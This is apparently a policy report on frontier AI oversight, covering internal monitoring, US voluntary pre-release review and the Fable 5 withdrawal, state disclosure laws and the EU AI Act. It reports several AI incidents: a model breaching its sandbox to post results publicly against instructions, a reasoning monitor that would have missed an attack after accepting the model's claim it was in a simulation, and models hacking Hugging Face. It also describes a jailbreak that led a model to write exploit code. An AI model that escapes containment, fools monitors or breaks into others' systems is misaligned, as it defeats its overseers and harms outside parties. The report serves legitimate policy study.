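OpenAI's experience supports limited internal use under close monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved in ways OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. On one task, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests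 based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

That approach means accepting some risk to discover what the tests missed, and OpenAI decided for itself how much. An outside reviewer could check whether the monitor works and whether the company responds to its warnings. The check would need to be demanding, because monitors can fail too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but that a separate monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

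Monitoring requires 20% more computing during development, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But its advantage over a single review before internal use is that it continues as the model changes. The most practical arrangement would have outsiders inspect the containment before any high-risk test, examine the model after a large gain in capability, and return regularly to check the monitoring. Evaluators stationed inside the company could do this with less delay, provided they don't come to depend on the company as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories.

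## Voluntary federal review in the United States, 2024 to 2026

Finding a danger protects the public only if someone acts on the finding (the factor *a* in the formula above). Federal testers rely on developers to respond to a bad result. In June 2026, the government and a developer disagreed about how serious one result was, and the government used export law to enforce its position.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

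Federal testing began in August 2024, under President Biden, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to new models before release. Both companies have offered their models for testing since then, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. After the administration changed, CAISI renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the new national AI plan. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says the agreements also allow tests after release and that specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation.

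A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. UK AISI found that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person 20 hours. The White House began to consider a formal review system.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president probably couldn't force developers to take part. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. President Biden had used it in 2023 to require testing, in an order that President Trump later rescinded. Ball and Frazier thought the act was a poor fit because it concerns contracts and supplies for defence and has no provision for handing over a new product for inspection.

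They proposed a voluntary test lasting two or three weeks before launch. They thought developers would accept it because no company wants to be blamed for cyberattacks carried out with a model it kept from federal testers, and because taking part would help prevent a mandatory scheme. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could use an existing fund to help public bodies and companies strengthen their defences. The government would use the test period to prepare for the model's arrival, not to decide whether the model was safe enough to sell.

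Executive Order 14409 adopted much of this approach. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to partners, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30.

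The difference matters commercially because, at the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the cost of matching a given model drops by about 47% in 90 days, 19% in 30 days and 9% in 14 days. The rest of the signed order closely resembled the draft. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

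### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to build the review scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work and had to consult the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI. The order doesn't name CAISI, although the Commerce Department had made it the industry's main point of contact.

The first step is the classified cyber test that sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, but must consult other officials first. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.

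If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside organisations receive the model, which may be well before the public launch. If partners get a model on 1 July and the public on 1 August, the government could have it from 1 June. This closes one of the timing gaps described at the start, because partners no longer receive the model before reviewers do. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

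The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let critical infrastructure operators use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can use it against them. The government must agree to protect the developer's secrets while it holds the model.

Finally, section 3 rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without support from a statute, and the order cites none. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and a standard provision in section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

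The order has no rule for what happens when a test goes badly. It does not require the developer to fix a flaw, or the government to say what would satisfy it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests having federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, but many of these centres already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies.

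### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

The first serious dispute came a week after the order, before the new framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for use in cyber defence.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* recounts that an unnamed source told Axios the government had approved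 the release. It is unclear what such an approval would have meant, because neither CAISI's agreements nor the order gave anyone the job of approving a release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past a safeguard. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to the administration. The NSA reviewed the findings and officials judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

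On Friday 12 June, about six senior officials joined three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that the method was narrow and posed no serious threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him, "You're making the wrong decision." At 5:21 p.m., a little over four hours after officials first contacted the company, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

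The letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in any country. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

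Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson of Reuters, who saw the letter. Sacks defended the decision, saying that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

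Officials also complained about Anthropic's response. One said that its unwillingness to deal with the problem had damaged trust (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking said that promptly fixing the problem or pausing would have avoided the controls (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

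Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could also find them. All eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if the government withdrew every model with a flaw of this kind.

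The comparison with other models is good evidence about the outputs Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what the method might have led to. CAISI found with ChatGPT Agent that a flaw that looks useless alone can become part of a working attack. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the hacking abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual, but its first statement, on 12 June, described only the identification of minor vulnerabilities. The exploit code appeared in its account of 30 June.

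The government's evidence is harder to assess because officials described it mainly in general terms. They ran their own tests, but the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the bypass made it possible to find previously unknown flaws. Those reports contradict Anthropic's description. An independent tester with access to the Amazon report could have settled that point fairly quickly.

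The two sides also measured different things. Suppose Fable 5 without safeguards could carry out 100 kinds of attack that no other public model could, and Amazon's method unlocked none of them. Anthropic would count the added danger as zero, but an official might still worry about all 100, because one gap in the safeguards suggests others. Officials said they weren't concerned about rival models with the same flaw because none was as capable as Mythos.

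Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. No repair by Anthropic could have addressed this concern. Ball and Frazier give a similar purpose for testing, which is to give defenders a head start. But the government should have asked for that extra time before 9 June, while it was testing the model and the public did not yet have it.

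The two sides had also been fighting since February, when a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models led the Defense Department to try to label the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic. Without a published standard, outsiders can't easily rule out that the controls were retaliation, though this history doesn't show that the security concern was false.

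### Whether export law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters are quick to issue because they require no public consultation, and the department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear.

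The weakest point is the claim that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

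Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that foreign companies can ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it. The same reasoning would apply to finished software, since a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code, but the regulations exclude finished software from the relevant rule on releases to foreigners. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a limited set of countries but restricted every foreign national.

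An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. The legal doubt matters for judging the voluntary scheme because the government's ability to stop a release depended on this law. If a court rejected the Commerce Department's interpretation, officials might have only persuasion to rely on the next time a developer refused.

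### How the restrictions ended

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. By then several agencies had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

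Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of attempts, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older Anthropic model answers instead. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown.

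Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Voluntary agreements rarely carry such a direct penalty, and in Han and colleagues' model this kind of penalty is what stops developers from cheating.

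Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff and computing power to the tests and to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks. These commitments give reviewers more than the order asked for, and they apply to all of these areas, while the order's tests cover only cyberattacks.

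Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. In the first draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, or is easy to discover. Amodei and the officials disagreed mainly about the first two criteria. With a shared scale, they would still have disagreed, but they would have had a specific question to test before anyone withdrew the model.

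### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. It showed the government the model's capabilities before the launch, and officials asked it not to release the model to everyone at once. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and that this arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

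The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public already have it? | Yes, for three days | No |
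| What the government used | A licence requirement backed by penalties | A request |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody outside Anthropic | Partners known to the government |
| When the government cleared it | 30 June, after 18 days | 8 July, after 12 days |

The GPT-5.6 release followed the order's plan more closely, since selected partners received the model before the public did. It also disrupted fewer people, because nobody had come to depend on the model. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. The company could legally have refused to delay its launch, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did.

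### A framework that only some companies have read

Federal agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies, including Meta and Nvidia, and told them that the White House would not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended.

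The order makes the tests and the coverage threshold secret but does not classify the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official acknowledged that the framework is not classified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft, but did not name the others.

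People briefed on the document described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the document covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. Several officials from different parts of the administration would run the review.

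The limit on employees is a useful addition because it would reduce the risk from internal use during the review. But its benefit may be small, since officials encouraged companies to send models that were almost ready for launch, and by then staff may have used a model for months.

Smaller developers objected that they might have to follow rules they had never seen. A company that doesn't know what the government tests can't prepare for the tests. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some firms that had missed the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme. In a voluntary scheme, this secrecy would lower *s*, the chance that a developer submits its model.

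Open-weight developers had a different complaint. The framework leaves out their models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also found. Avoiding the delay could help them catch up. But Nolan reports that some of these developers expect customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and that others don't know whether they could submit a model.

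Leaving open-weight models out of the framework is hard to defend on safety grounds when they are near the frontier. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran on servers the company controlled. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded, so review before release is most valuable for open models. The administration's best reply is that these models are not yet as capable as the leading closed ones. That was fair in August, but the gap could close. Chinese developers are a separate problem, because the scheme depends on companies that want to stay in the US government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

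Groups outside the industry also objected. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but asks for the standards, requirements and procedures. It argues that sharing them only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needs to see the framework before writing a law.

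The same month, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its release, so a ban on sharing would exclude one of the most experienced testers.

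### Whether voluntary review worked

Supporters of voluntary review can point to how quickly the government acted. It learned of a possible danger within three days of the launch and had the model offline that evening. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a stronger safeguard and had promised reviewers more access. The public release of OpenAI's next model was delayed by less than two weeks. An approval requirement would have held up every covered model, including these two, whether or not anyone had found a problem.

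Acting after release can also remove most of the risk. If an unsafe model creates the same small chance of a serious attack on each day of its first year, withdrawing it after three days avoids 362 of the 365 days of exposure, or about 99%. If nobody finds the problem until day 100, withdrawal avoids only 73%. These figures hold only if misuse stops when access does. An attacker who spent the three days collecting vulnerabilities could keep exploiting them afterwards, so withdrawal would reduce the risk from hacking by less.

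Critics reply that the case went wrong at almost every point where a review scheme should help. Transformer calls the result an arbitrary system, imposed after the event and based on another company's report rather than a formal test or agreed threshold. The government had access before launch and could have raised its concerns then. Instead, customers lost a product they had begun to build into their work, and the company learned the standard for safeguards only when officials decided it had not met it.

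The lack of rules also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have taken the same action against Mythos, but worries that a president with no published criteria could favour one company over another or give political allies early access without outsiders knowing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes heavy regulation, has also called the arrangement "de facto licensing". Ball and Frazier had presented voluntary testing as the best way to avoid a mandatory scheme, yet within two months both leading developers were waiting for the government's permission.

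The voluntary review itself did not stop a dangerous release, whether officials or Anthropic were right about the bypass. If it was grave, as officials said, thousands of hours of testing had missed it, and it was caught by luck through a report from one of Anthropic's investors. If it was minor, as Anthropic said, the testing had reached a sound conclusion that the government overrode, and a very large number of users lost access for 18 days as a result.

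The voluntary relationship helped with the repair. CAISI had already tested the old safeguards and could compare the new ones with them, and technical staff in the government and at Anthropic knew each other's work. But officials got the model withdrawn by threatening penalties under a law. That law's application to AI is doubtful, and it works only on models that a company can switch off.

The government's power to intervene is therefore worth keeping, but the way it used that power in June is a poor model for the future. Most of the damage came from a lack of rules that the government could adopt without requiring approval before release. Officials could have said in advance how serious a bypass must be to justify a suspension, who decides, what evidence the developer may see and how long the developer has to fix the problem. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a stricter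 approach, mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On the day it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

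## Laws that require disclosure but leave the methods to developers

Three American states have frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act all require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. In all three states, developers choose their own tests and do not need permission to release a model, and the laws do not give the government power to block unsafe models.

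After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, California chose to require disclosure but leave the methods to developers. Newsom also commissioned the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues explain that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public unprotected. California therefore trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to choose the methods, and government bodies verify their claims. This approach was also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine schemes, found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

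### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these.

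| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release |
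| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protect staff who report dangers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | Monthly updates to the person who used that channel |

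A developer can publish the transparency report with the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

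The definition of a reportable incident is narrow and covers four kinds. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

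The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A company earning $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the fine matters less than the bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides a serious incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

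Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed, explain why where they can, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule is probably less well protected. Employees covered by SB 53 have fairly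 strong protection, because once they show that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### What New York and Illinois add

According to Dunne (2026), the three state laws appear to be coordinated, with California setting disclosure rules, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring an audit. New York placed its office in the state's financial regulator, and its duties begin in January 2027. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the New York act. Like New York, Illinois sets a separate maximum fine for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins.

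Outside evaluation was the hardest requirement to pass. California lawmakers added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators but don't have to use them. New York passed an audit requirement but dropped it before the final version. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes New York's change to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

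Illinois kept the requirement, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its annual audits check whether a company has followed its own framework. An auditor could object if a developer skipped a test it had promised, but would have no clear basis for objecting that the test was too easy. The audits don't begin until 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same start date for large developers' frameworks.

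### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act is more demanding because it regulates what developers do as well as what they disclose. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find flaws, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. The EU covers more risks than American law does, including, according to CSIS, large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Developers still choose many of their methods, and no authority has to approve a model before release.

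Most developers show compliance through a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary; Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Once European standards exist, a developer can follow those instead. A developer that uses neither still has the same duties and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The code specifies much that SB 53 leaves open. Signatories must arrange independent outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as theft of weights within five, and a death within ten. They must give regulators the framework and a report on each model, but they only have to publish summaries, and only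 when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. This may explain how Mistral could sign the code and still have no public framework in June 2026. European regulators can therefore learn more than California's do, though the European public may learn less than California's.

The act's recitals call for simpler ways for small companies to comply without excessive costs, and the code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the Commission's AI Office for help with evaluations. A small company with a systemic-risk model still has to manage the risk, so this relief mainly affects how it does so.

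The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, roughly 300 times California's penalty for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

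### Frameworks and alleged breaches in the first year

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish their frameworks, which was optional in practice under the Seoul commitments. In response, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anthropic's equivalent went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks.

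Following a framework has been harder. OpenAI's new framework commits the company to assess each model for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

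OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explains how those practices fit the regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a rating for them under the older framework. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results of catastrophic-risk assessments done under the framework. Harmful manipulation falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so omitting it is less clearly a breach of that duty. A court would have to decide how much of the framework OpenAI had to carry out and publish for each model.

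The case shows an advantage of disclosure law over a pledge. Outsiders could compare a specific promise with three releases, and the attorney general could act if the releases broke it. If the Midas Project is right, though, the maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million.

### The incident that nobody had to report

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the law has no general category for a model that breaks into another company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, blamed the decision to adopt the narrower law.

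The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise the outsider's confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI's definition would need widening because it might not cover a model that tampers with someone's software without taking any data, as a model tried to do in UK AISI's incident.

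California has still acted against OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His central allegation is that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A developer can thus be sued over an incident too small to report under SB 53. But the investigation began only after OpenAI had made the hack public, and a less open company might have avoided it.

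The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, to review the reports, but gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company. The attorney general can use a subpoena, though that is better suited to investigating a suspected breach than to routine checking. California so far relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report, and Singer and colleagues want the state to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

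### More disclosure without proof of more safety

Published frameworks are useful only if readers can follow how they change. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Developers gave some explanation for eight of those revisions, but someone reading only the explanations could not have identified 64% of the material changes in those eight. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment affected is counted as enough to identify a change.

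Of the existing commitments that changed materially, developers weakened, removed or relocated 75%. They didn't clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from a threshold for AI speeding up research, leaving "substantially accelerating" without a figure, yet its announcement described its capability levels as sharper. But developers also added 173 new commitments, so the study doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

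SB 53 did not visibly change this. Explanations failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, and Zhu does not claim it did. Language models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of the author. The models' codings differed most often on whether a developer had announced a change clearly or only partly. These differences affect the 64% figure more than the finding that most changes weakened a commitment.

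SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The European code also requires a changelog stating how the framework changed. A developer could satisfy either requirement with a general remark about making its safeguards more flexible. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This should take little extra work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, though not of its largest one.

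Even perfect disclosure would not show that models had become safer, and when disclosure is incomplete, reports can rise whether incidents rise or fall. Suppose developers report 4 of 20 serious incidents one year and 12 of 15 the next. Reports have tripled while incidents have fallen by a quarter. If incidents had instead doubled to 40 and developers still reported 12, the official figures would be the same.

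Better evidence would come from comparing risks before and after the law, ideally both at companies it covers and at similar companies it doesn't. Testers could measure how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards, or how often models attack outside systems under fixed conditions. Nobody has published such a comparison for SB 53. With a simple before-and-after study, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of the European code, since OpenAI wrote one framework to satisfy both.

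### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

Disclosure laws mainly regulate how a developer works, on the theory that a careful company will make safer products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a more ambitious version of that idea with medical software. Its usual reviews suited devices that change every few years, while software companies wanted to update their products every few weeks.

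In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, for a pre-certification pilot. It planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a culture of finding problems early. A company that passed could release its lower-risk software without prior review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, the company would collect data on how the software performed with real patients, so the FDA could catch what the shorter review had missed.

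The FDA could not turn this into a working programme. American law requires it to classify and review devices by the risk of each product, and a good appraisal of the manufacturer can't replace that review. Three senators had questioned the agency's authority in 2018. The FDA therefore tried the approach on a few products alongside its existing procedures, which left too little evidence to show whether a good appraisal predicted safe software. Its final report, in September 2022, concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law and that a new one would need legislation.

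The legal obstacle is smaller for AI, because no American statute requires product-by-product review of frontier models. A state can add duties for developers without removing an existing review requirement. The FDA's plan also depended on performance data after release to justify lighter review beforehand. SB 53 provides much weaker feedback, since its incident reports leave out most failures that cause no serious harm.

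### Weak frameworks and enforceable promises

The main objection to these laws is that a developer can comply by promising very little. Suppose one company promises ten tests before each release and completes nine, while another promises two and completes both. Only the first has broken the law, although it did far more testing. A cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less next time. The OpenAI case illustrates the same problem, since the allegations rest on risk tiers that SB 53 never required the company to adopt.

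There is no sign yet that the law has had this effect. In Zhu's data, developers weakened 78% of the commitments they changed before SB 53 took effect and 72% of those they changed afterward. There were too few revisions for this difference to mean much, and companies may become more guarded after a rival pays a penalty.

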